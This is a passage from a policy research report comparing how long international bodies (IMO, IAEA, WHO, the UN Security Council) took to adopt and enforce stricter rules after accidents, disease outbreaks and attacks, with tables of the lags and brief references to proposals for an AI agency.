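Tacit acceptance cannot explain why governments agreed to stricter rules in the first place. The US double-hull proposal succeeded only after Congress had made double hulls a condition of entry to US ports. Owners trading there would have to comply whatever IMO decided, so other governments had less reason to resist and some reason to prefer a common standard. The Exxon Valdez spill also changed opinion within IMO, so the US law was probably not the only cause. But the outcomes in 1973 and 1978 suggest that a US request after a serious accident was not enough by itself.

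European pressure worked in a similar way, though at first it was more of a threat. The EU regulation banning single-hull tankers dates from 2002 and cites IMO's decision of April 2001 on the post-Erika timetable, so IMO members were negotiating under the threat of a regional law that the EU might pass. The environmental news service edie reported, however, that the EU had acted to ban the tankers more than a year before IMO agreed the timetable.

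After the Prestige spill, Spain legislated alone to restrict the entry of single-hull tankers, according to Steamship Mutual (2003), a shipowners' insurer. It also reported that in April 2003 all fifteen EU members proposed a faster global phase-out and an immediate ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. IMO adopted a version of both within eight months. The independent tanker owners' association responded by calling IMO "the appropriate body" for such rules, according to *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). Owners may well have preferred a strict global rule to a different one in each region.

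A state strong enough to act alone can also decline to be bound by the international rules that follow. The United States had done the most to bring in double hulls. But according to MarineLink, it declared on 12 February 2002 that the revised phase-out would not bind it without its express approval, citing differences from its 1990 Act. MARPOL allows any party to do this, and the United States still applied its own law in its ports.

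### Where the fast route stops

Tacit acceptance makes it easy to tighten existing rules but not to regulate new subjects. Under Article 16, an amendment to an annex must relate to what that annex already covers. A new annex needs explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, whose fleets must make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The scope of the first treaty therefore limits what states can later add by tacit acceptance, though they can sometimes interpret that scope generously, as they did when they put anti-terrorism measures into a convention on safety at sea.

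The procedure also does not speed up the replacement of ships. IMO phased in double hulls over many years because shipyards could not have converted or replaced every tanker at once without severely disrupting trade. Before IMO's decision after the Erika spill, Japan's transport ministry estimated that the proposals might create demand for an additional 30 million deadweight tons of new tankers in 2003 alone. In November 2009, more than twenty years after the Exxon Valdez spill, industry sources still counted about 820 single-hull tankers, including 90 of the largest crude carriers.

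## How quickly did the nuclear agency gain powers after accidents and after Iraq?

Six months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, a new treaty obliged states to warn one another of nuclear accidents. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, more than six years passed before the first state accepted stronger inspection powers for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body linked to the United Nations. Dozens of states still have not accepted them. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 led to no new treaty on nuclear safety.

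### From the bomb to an inspectorate

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on controlling atomic energy. In June Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishing a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

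The Soviet Union wanted states to ban the bomb first, and it would not give up its veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

President Eisenhower proposed something much more modest in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, an agency that would receive nuclear material from the major powers and help other countries use it peacefully. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb too. States adopted the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, almost twelve years after Hiroshima but less than four after the speech. The speech may be the fairer starting point, because the agency was not meant only to limit military use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its purpose as promoting peaceful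 nuclear energy as well.

At first the IAEA could inspect only the plants and materials that a state had agreed to place under its checks, often as a condition of buying them from abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 (Infobae, *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso*, 2026), requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting the material to weapons. They reached this scope almost 25 years after the bombings. The IAEA still cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. Its Board of Governors, a smaller group of member states that runs the agency between general meetings, can only refer the case to the Security Council.

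The IAEA is probably the best-known example of states setting up a modest body and strengthening it later. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and accepts that the nuclear regime took decades to build. He expects the path for AI to be similarly long, but made up of moderate steps.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

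Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure and then played down its severity, according to The Option Space, an online newsletter. Fallout spread across much of Europe, but no treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

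The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for such a treaty on 5 May, nine days after the explosion. On 21 May the IAEA's Board arranged for government experts to draft two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat, adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the accident.

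The drafters could work from two sets of non-binding IAEA guidelines, one from 1984 on emergency assistance and one from 1985 on reporting radioactive releases that might cross a border. These dealt with many of the same subjects as the conventions. Both Cold War blocs also already belonged to the IAEA. The Option Space doubts that states could have produced two conventions in five months anywhere else, which seems right, although nobody can test it.

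The notification convention entered into force almost at once because it needed the consent of only three states, a far lower threshold than MARPOL's. A state could consent by signature alone, without later ratification. Three states consented on the day the convention opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and it took effect on 27 October 1986. The assistance convention also needed three states and entered into force on 26 February 1987.

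Because the threshold was so low, the six-month lag is a poor measure of how many states had joined. The Soviet Union ratified the notification convention in December 1986, but the United States did so only in September 1988. The convention now has 136 parties, four of them international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

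### How much the conventions demanded

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect radiological safety in another state. The government must then report the time, place and nature of the accident, along with other data needed to assess it. The report goes to the IAEA, and to the affected states either directly or through the agency.

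The convention sets no numerical threshold for a release that matters abroad, so the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether it must report it. A government that wanted to hide an accident could use that discretion. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily, and the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT said they would.

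The assistance convention is also undemanding. A state that receives a request for help must say promptly whether it can provide any, and on what terms, but it does not have to send anything.

Neither convention required a government to change a reactor or admit an inspector, so joining was easy, and refusing so soon after Chernobyl would have been embarrassing. Differences in procedure therefore only partly explain why MARPOL took longer, since it was also expensive for shipowners and ports.

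States took much longer to agree on a treaty about how to run reactors safely. Many governments regarded reactor safety as a national matter, but the subject became more urgent around 1990, when the condition of Soviet-designed plants in eastern Europe became better known. An IAEA conference supported the idea of a convention in September 1991. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. Entry into force this time required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a nuclear installation that had started operating.

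Even the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is mild, with no mandatory inspections and no penalties. Each party must assess the safety of its plants, prepare for emergencies and have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years it must also submit a report for the other parties to question at a review meeting. The first review meeting took place in April 1999, thirteen years after the Chernobyl accident.

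The lag can be counted from 1986 because Chernobyl showed that year that a badly designed and badly run reactor could harm other countries. The conventions of 1986 dealt with what a government should do after an accident, not with how to prevent one. Chernobyl was not the only reason for the later convention, however, and counting from the 1991 conference would cut the lag to about five years.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

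On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, but the plant released very little radioactivity. Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own rules. The IAEA reconsidered its safety standards, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 it launched Operational Safety Review Teams. These teams of experts examine how a plant is run, but only if its government invites them.

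At the time of Three Mile Island, no general treaty obliged states to report an accident whose fallout might cross a border. The Option Space argues that the accident produced no treaty because it exposed failings that the United States could fix at home and no gap in international law. That is a reasonable account of how governments saw the accident, but the gap did exist. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 show that officials had recognized the problem before Chernobyl, and governments chose to leave it to voluntary rules. Counting from Three Mile Island, the duty to warn took 7 years 7 months.

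In December 1979, within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, the US industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, compares their performance and puts pressure on weak operators. After Chernobyl, operators worldwide used it as a model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Neither body imposes obligations on states, so this report's counting rule doesn't treat either as the end of the lag. They may still have done more for day-to-day safety than a treaty that only requires governments to send reports.

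An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. At a ministerial conference in June, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, suggested that international experts review randomly chosen plants, covering about one reactor in ten over three years. The Board approved an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it on 22 September. States agreed on the plan in about six months, close to the pace of 1986, but it was not binding. It encouraged governments to invite reviews and did not adopt Amano's proposal for random selection.

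In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. States would have to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. They would also have to upgrade existing plants towards the same aim, which could be expensive.

The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 but could not agree on the amendment. The United States was among those opposed, partly because ratification could take years and leave states with different duties. The parties instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. Parties are expected to address these principles in their regular reports.

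The European Union had already written a similar aim into a directive binding its members in July 2014. Outside such regional law, Fukushima has led to no new safety obligation in more than fifteen years, so it counts as an unresolved case. This may be because most of the damage was in Japan. It may also be because the two duties missing in 1986 already existed in 2011, and any further step meant telling governments how to build or upgrade their plants.

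### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and placed its declared nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that it had also been running a large secret programme to make weapons material. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency had visited regularly. On 18 July 1991 the agency's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state. That date is a reasonable point from which to measure the lag.

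Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type the NPT requires, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the declaration. Inspectors usually visited agreed points in declared facilities. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, this worked well for declared material but left the agency poorly equipped to find anything a state had concealed.

The Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping powers inside Iraq in April 1991, but they applied only to that defeated state. To find secret programmes elsewhere, the agency used its existing agreements more fully and persuaded governments to accept new ones.

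### What the agency could do under existing authority

In February 1992, seven months after the finding on Iraq, the Board reaffirmed the agency's existing right under safeguards agreements to request special inspections of places that routine inspections didn't cover. It also called on states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. The usual deadline had been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which left little time to prepare inspections.

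The first serious test came in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board had not needed a new treaty to demand the inspection, but it could not force North Korea to admit the inspectors.

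The agency began a broader reform late in 1993. According to *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA*, it was named "Programme 93+2" because the Board wanted results in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The IAEA divided the proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures that existing agreements allowed, including early design information, satellite imagery and environmental sampling. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that can reveal undeclared activities.

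The Board allowed Part 1 to go ahead in June 1995, almost four years after the finding on Iraq. Part 1 did not need any parliament's approval. Most of the delay came from deciding what to do, testing the methods and winning the Board's support. The response was much slower than the aviation audits that followed the attacks of 2001.

Even where the agency already had authority, it sometimes needed states' agreement to act. To get design information earlier, it had to change its detailed arrangements with each state. Iran did not accept the change until 2003, and in 2007 it said it would stop applying the change.

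### What needed new consent

Part 2 covered information and access that the existing agreements did not provide. States would report on their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and let inspectors visit places throughout it. They would also describe research that involved no nuclear material, and report the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to NTI (2021), a US nuclear security organization, states would give inspectors visas that allowed repeated entry for at least a year. Inspectors could normally visit a location with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with only two hours' notice.

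In 1996 the Board created a committee to negotiate the text of the Model Additional Protocol, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, a history from a US national laboratory. The committee finished in less than a year. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* attributes the short negotiation to the fairly complete draft that the IAEA's staff had prepared. The Board approved the protocol on 15 May 1997, 5 years and 10 months after its finding on Iraq.

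Most of that time was spent on work before the negotiation began. The same staff had to deal with Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, while negotiating safeguards with Argentina and Brazil. Rockwood, who negotiated the protocol for the agency, describes 1991 to 1993 as demanding for these reasons. She also traces the protocol's origins to before the Iraqi discovery, so 1991 may again be too late a starting point.

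The Board's approval of the protocol did not bind any state, because the text was a model for separate agreements between the IAEA and each state. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a US government analysis, explains that the new measures take effect in a state only when it brings its own protocol into force. This avoided the wait for a set number of ratifications that delayed MARPOL, but the Board could not vote to impose the protocol on a state that did not want it.

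| Shock | Measure | Lag to adoption | Lag to force or first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA Statute | 11 years 3 months | Almost 12 years |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | No obligation | No obligation |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention | 5 months | 6 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Assistance convention | 5 months | 10 months |
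| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 2 months | 10 years 6 months |
| Iraq, July 1991 | Special inspections (existing power) | 7 months | 1 year 7 months (demand on North Korea, refused) |
| Iraq, July 1991 | Model Additional Protocol | 5 years 10 months | 6 years 5 months (first state bound) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | New worldwide safety obligation | Unresolved | More than 15 years |

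### Who has accepted the protocol

Australia was the first state to bring an additional protocol into force, on 12 December 1997, according to the list of dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Indonesia's protocol entered into force the day it signed, in September 1999, and Japan's a year after it signed. The fifteen members of the European Union signed in September 1998, and their protocols all entered into force on 30 April 2004, more than five years later.

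That date is a fair choice for wide coverage among states without nuclear weapons, since Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also had large nuclear industries, were already bound. It gives a lag of 12 years 9 months. The lag would be longer if measured by number of states, as Rediff reported that only 89 had ratified by January 2009, when the US protocol took effect more than ten years after signature.

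The count also gives equal weight to commitments that differ in strength. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every provision of the model, but nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures to accept. According to NTI, the protocols of the five recognized nuclear powers and India differ significantly from the model. Inspectors therefore do not have the same rights under the United States' or China's protocol as under Japan's.

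IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives the latest official total, 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. The total was 141 in March 2023, so progress has become slow, 28 years after the Board approved the model protocol.

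A smaller reform has also been slow. States with very little nuclear material can have an agreement that suspends most ordinary safeguards. In 2005 the Board decided that the standard text was too weak, because it excused these states from making an initial report and suspended the agency's right to inspect. Changing each agreement required only an exchange of letters, but twenty years later 13 states still had the old text in operation. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them.

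A state outside the protocol can have nothing to hide. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are absent from the IAEA's list, but they have a joint agency that checks nuclear material in both countries. However, because each state can decline the protocol, it is least effective for the states under the most suspicion. Iraq's protocol entered into force only in October 2012, 21 years after the discovery that prompted the reform.

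An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, under its nuclear deal with six powers.

The agency can also lose access it once had, as it has in Iran. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in September 2026 that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors after new US and Israeli attacks earlier in the year. Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported that inspectors had made no on-site checks for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June. The IAEA had already lost continuous knowledge of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, after the first attacks in June 2025.

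## How long did the health regulations take after SARS and after COVID-19?

The main international rules on disease outbreaks changed 4 years 3 months after SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, alarmed governments in March 2003. But states had ordered this revision in May 1995, 12 years before it took effect. After COVID-19, which killed far more people, a narrower set of amendments took almost 5 years 8 months to enter into force. A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, was still not open for signature in November 2026.

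### Rules for three diseases

The Assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. Every member state has a seat in the Assembly. The regulations bind all members except those that reject them or enter reservations within a set period, according to the American Society of International Law's briefing *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*. This rule resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, except that a government can reject WHO's regulations only for itself and cannot help block them for others.

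The Assembly first used this power in 1951 to adopt rules on six diseases, and later renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. It removed typhus and relapsing fever from the list in 1969, and smallpox in 1981 after its eradication. That left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases that governments had discussed at the first international conference on the subject in 1851 (Fidler 2005, *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*).

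States had to report outbreaks of these diseases and keep their restrictions on trade and travel within limits, but they often did neither. Governments had a reason not to report outbreaks, because a report could reduce a country's exports and tourism. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, add that the old text let WHO use only information that governments supplied, so a government could hide an outbreak by not reporting it.

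HIV/AIDS spread around the world but never became reportable under the regulations. Officials considered adding it but decided not to, partly because states were already ignoring their duties. For decades, governments could have extended the list through the Assembly without waiting for ratification, but they made little use of this fast procedure, and the most prominent changes they made with it were removals.

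### Eight slow years

On 12 May 1995 the Assembly instructed WHO's Director-General to revise the regulations. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) attributes this to the growth of air travel and the appearance of new health threats. Infectious diseases had been resurging in the early 1990s, but no single outbreak marks the start of the problem, so the date of the instruction is the best available starting point before SARS. Counting from that date probably understates the lag somewhat, because the rules were already known to be weak.

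WHO concluded that lengthening the list of diseases states must report would not be enough, because the next threat might be one that nobody had identified. One alternative was to have states report groups of symptoms before doctors knew the cause. WHO tried this in pilot studies, found that it did not work and dropped it. Some of the delay was therefore useful, because it kept states from writing an unworkable duty into law, as they had with MARPOL's first rules on chemicals.

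Before the regulations were revised, WHO staff had already begun to follow up reports from unofficial sources, although the regulations provided only for reports from governments. When the revision was complete, WHO officials said that it largely reflected informal procedures of recent years, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005).

### What SARS changed

SARS appeared in China in late 2002, and WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. The Chinese government initially feared that disclosing the outbreak would harm the country's economy and foreign trade. The regulations did not require it to report SARS, which was not one of the three notifiable diseases.

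The Assembly responded on 28 May, 11 weeks after the alert. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) describes a resolution confirming that WHO could verify outbreaks using all available sources, official or not, and investigate on the spot when necessary. In a second resolution, members asked WHO to use the lessons of SARS in revising the regulations.

The first resolution passed quickly because it approved something WHO was already doing, much as the IAEA's Board reaffirmed its right to special inspections after the discoveries in Iraq. The resolution did not require governments to report anything new, but it made secrecy less useful because WHO could now question a government about a newspaper report with the Assembly's explicit support.

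Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" for the revision, which had made slow progress since 1995 and accelerated once countries had contained the outbreak. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review published ten years after SARS, also concludes that the outbreak made finishing the revision more urgent. Before this, WHO had mainly consulted technical experts. Hardiman's *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012) reports that member states then took control of the draft and negotiated every part of it. Fear of an avian influenza pandemic added to the pressure.

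The Assembly adopted the new text on 23 May 2005, 2 years 2 months after the SARS alert and ten years after the original order. The regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007, because the text set a period of 24 months from the day WHO notified its members of the adoption. In May 2006 the Assembly urged states to comply voluntarily at once because of avian influenza.

The main figure of 4 years 3 months is counted from SARS, which WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, called "a wake-up call for all of us" in *New commitments and responsibilities for WHO and States* (2007), a statement from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Work on the revision had begun eight years before SARS, so the figure measures only how long states took to finish it.

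### From reporting to being able to detect

The 2005 regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a requirement that states report any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", including one caused by chemicals or radioactive material. A government has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO. It must also answer within 24 hours when WHO asks about a report from another source.

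The regulations include questions to help officials judge what to report. British researchers tested a draft of the questions on 30 events from the 2003 national disease bulletin for England and Wales. Officials would have had to report 12 of them, including every one that might have become an international emergency. The test suggested that the questions would identify serious events, but it could not show whether a government that wanted to conceal an event would answer them honestly.

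The Director-General gained the power to declare an international emergency, after advice from a committee of experts, and to recommend temporary measures. She first used it in April 2009 for a new strain of influenza, 6 years 1 month after the SARS alert. That lag is a poor measure of the speed of the reform, because she could use the power only when another emergency occurred. The committee met on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to call it. Several countries still imposed trade and travel restrictions that WHO had not recommended.

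Other duties took longer. Each state had until June 2012, nine years after SARS, to build the laboratories, staff and lines of communication to detect an outbreak, from local clinics up to the national government. A state with a plan could get two more years, and the Director-General could then grant another two. The regulations provided no money for this, and Baker and Fidler expected the lack of funding to be the hardest obstacle for poorer countries.

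Shortly before the 2012 deadline, Hardiman, who worked at WHO, called the missing capacities the biggest challenge in carrying out the regulations. WHO monitored progress with an annual questionnaire, which 156 of 194 states answered for 2011, up from 128 the year before. Some of the states with the greatest difficulties did not answer. Only about a fifth of states declared, based on their own assessments, that they had met the deadline.

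The regulations therefore reached wide coverage in 2007 if that means binding most states, but they still had not reached it nine years after SARS if it means that most states could do what the rules required.

### The slower response to COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, using the alert that the 2005 regulations had created, but many governments did not prepare for the virus to reach them. The Director-General's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March attracted much more attention, although the term had no legal meaning in the regulations.

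The Assembly called for an independent review on 19 May 2020, 110 days after the declaration. In 2021 the review panel found that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action" and called for a new convention on pandemics. In December 2021, 22 months after the declaration, the Assembly agreed to negotiate one. In May 2022 it also set up a group to negotiate changes to the regulations.

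Governments proposed more than 300 amendments, and the group began meeting in early November 2022. The Assembly adopted a final package on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session, after talks that nearly collapsed. This was 4 years 4 months after the emergency declaration, but the negotiation took only about 19 months of that. States spent the first 2 years 9 months reviewing what had gone wrong, deciding what to negotiate and collecting proposals, while also dealing with the pandemic.

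The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General can declare. They also set up a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee of states to help with compliance. The committee cannot punish anyone, but Phelan and Gostin count it as an advance because the regulations previously had no body to oversee compliance.

States had already shortened the last stage. In May 2022 the Assembly cut the wait before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting one from 18 months to ten. The old waiting period still applied to that change, so it took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package. The package entered into force on 19 September 2025, a year earlier than it would have under the old rule.

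### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, 5 years 4 months after the emergency declaration, but left an annex unfinished. The annex is meant to set out how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. No state can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO statement reprinted by Africa Global Village. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications.

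The dispute is mainly about what a country gets in return for sharing a virus. Vaccines reached poorer countries late during COVID-19, and their governments do not want to hand over samples again without a firm claim on the products made from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymous access would make it hard to know which company had used a sequence and owed something for it.

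African states have proposed keeping samples and data under the control of the countries or regions that supply them. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with the supplier and a separate contract with WHO on sharing the benefits. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, also reports the objection that manufacturers may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it. This reply is fair, but the objection still weakens the bargaining position of the states that supply samples.

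Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the May 2026 Assembly. Members then extended the deadline by a year, with the option of finishing earlier at a special session. A meeting in July 2026 ended without consensus, and in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories would take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

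WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex. If members meet it, governments will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after the emergency declaration. The case is still unresolved, and the lag to entry into force is already more than 6 years 9 months.

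### How the United States opted out

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO when he returned to office in January 2025, and other members completed the Pandemic Agreement without the United States. According to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025), the State Department considered the 2024 amendments to the regulations binding on the country despite the planned withdrawal, so the government needed to reject them explicitly.

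The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the period for rejection closed. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy. WHO's Director-General replied that the text respected sovereignty and that WHO could not order measures such as lockdowns. The previous secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had welcomed the amendments as progress.

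The opt-out rule let the amendments enter into force quickly, without a US Senate vote that might have taken years or failed. It also let a new US administration refuse them simply by notifying WHO, so the amendments lost one of the most important states before they took effect.

The United States has continued to oppose related texts. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*. States had planned to approve it by consensus in September, but the United States and a few others objected.

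### Does a larger crisis bring a faster response?

The reforms after COVID-19 were not much faster than those after SARS, although COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and SARS killed fewer than 800. This suggests that the size of a crisis does not determine the speed of the response.

| Starting point | Instrument | Lag to adoption | Lag to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to revise, May 1995 | 2005 regulations | 10 years | 12 years 1 month |
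| SARS alert, March 2003 | 2005 regulations | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | 2024 amendments | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Unresolved, more than 6 years 9 months |

States took twice as long to adopt new rules after COVID-19 as after SARS. The legal procedure cannot explain the difference, because both revisions of the regulations used the opt-out rule, and the new rules took effect sooner after adoption the second time.

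Two crises between SARS and COVID-19 also count against the claim. The 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 each killed many more people than SARS, but neither led to a major revision of the regulations. Expert committees reviewed how the regulations had worked in both crises and mostly told states to comply better with the existing text. The Assembly amended the regulations in 2014, but only to change the rules on yellow fever vaccination certificates.

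Governments probably acted quickly after SARS because the revision was already under way. Measured from its start in 1995, the revision that produced the 2005 regulations took more than twice as long as the amendments after COVID-19. There are too few cases to conclude that large crises slow governments down, but COVID-19 shows that even a very large crisis is not enough to make them act quickly.

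A large crisis may also make agreement harder. Governments were busy with COVID-19 for much of the first two years, and they disagreed about what China had disclosed and when. The pandemic also widened the negotiations. After SARS the main demand was for information, and under the 2005 text each country had to pay for its own laboratories. After COVID-19, poorer states also wanted money and a share of vaccines, and richer states had to weigh the cost to themselves and their drug companies. The United States, for instance, sought stronger protection for intellectual property in its vaccines during the 2024 talks. States left the exchange of pathogens for vaccines out of the 2024 amendments, and a year later they moved its details into the annex, which they still have not finished.

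## How fast can small groups of states and the Security Council act?

The UN Security Council imposed new legal duties on every UN member 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2013 it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons 37 days after a sarin attack near Damascus. WHO's full membership took more than four years from the start of COVID-19 to agree on new health rules. Small groups are faster partly because fewer governments have to agree, but their decisions either bind states that had no vote or don't apply to those states. Carrying out these decisions has often taken much longer than making them.

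### How resolution 1373 bound every state

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a decision. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council order measures against threats to international peace. When states join the UN, they promise to carry out the Council's decisions, so a new order needs no ratification.

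The Council had mostly used this power against particular countries, for example in its sanctions on Yugoslavia. Resolution 1373 of 28 September 2001 instead set general rules for all states, with no end date. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the Council adopted it unanimously in a three-minute meeting, so the members had presumably settled the text beforehand.

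The binding clauses begin "Decides that all States shall". They require states to make funding terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists safe haven and bring them to justice. In other clauses the Council only "calls upon" states to take steps such as sharing information and joining existing treaties.

The Council drew on one of those treaties, a convention against the financing of terrorism that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. Of the states that had joined by early April 2002, only four had done so before the attacks. The convention's central offence is to give or collect money while intending or knowing that it will pay for terrorism. The Council used much the same wording and required every state to make this a crime, including those that had not ratified the convention.

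The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, seven months after the attacks. The United Nations' *Treaty on Suppression of Financing of Terrorism Comes into Force* (2002) credits the Council's appeal with a "catalytic effect" on ratification, although the attacks must also have changed many governments' minds. The United States had proposed resolution 1373 but did not ratify the convention until 26 June 2002, because Congress first had to pass a law to implement it (Szasz, *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, 2002).

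The Council also set up a committee to monitor compliance, as it usually did when imposing sanctions. States had until 27 December 2001 to report what they had done. By 10 January 2002, 117 of the UN's 189 members had reported, according to an archived page from the US State Department's International Information Programs. By April 2003, only three states had never reported, though 51 were late with a second report, according to UN News' *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports* (2003). A letter to the UN Security Council (2003) shows that the number of late states had risen to 58 by the end of October.

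Almost every state therefore sent at least one report within 19 months of the attacks. But a government's report on its own laws is weak evidence of what its police and banks are doing. Experts working for the committee later began visiting states, and their assessments are more useful. According to The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025), whose author used to work with these experts, it is still unclear how far states act on the experts' recommendations. Most of the reports are not public.

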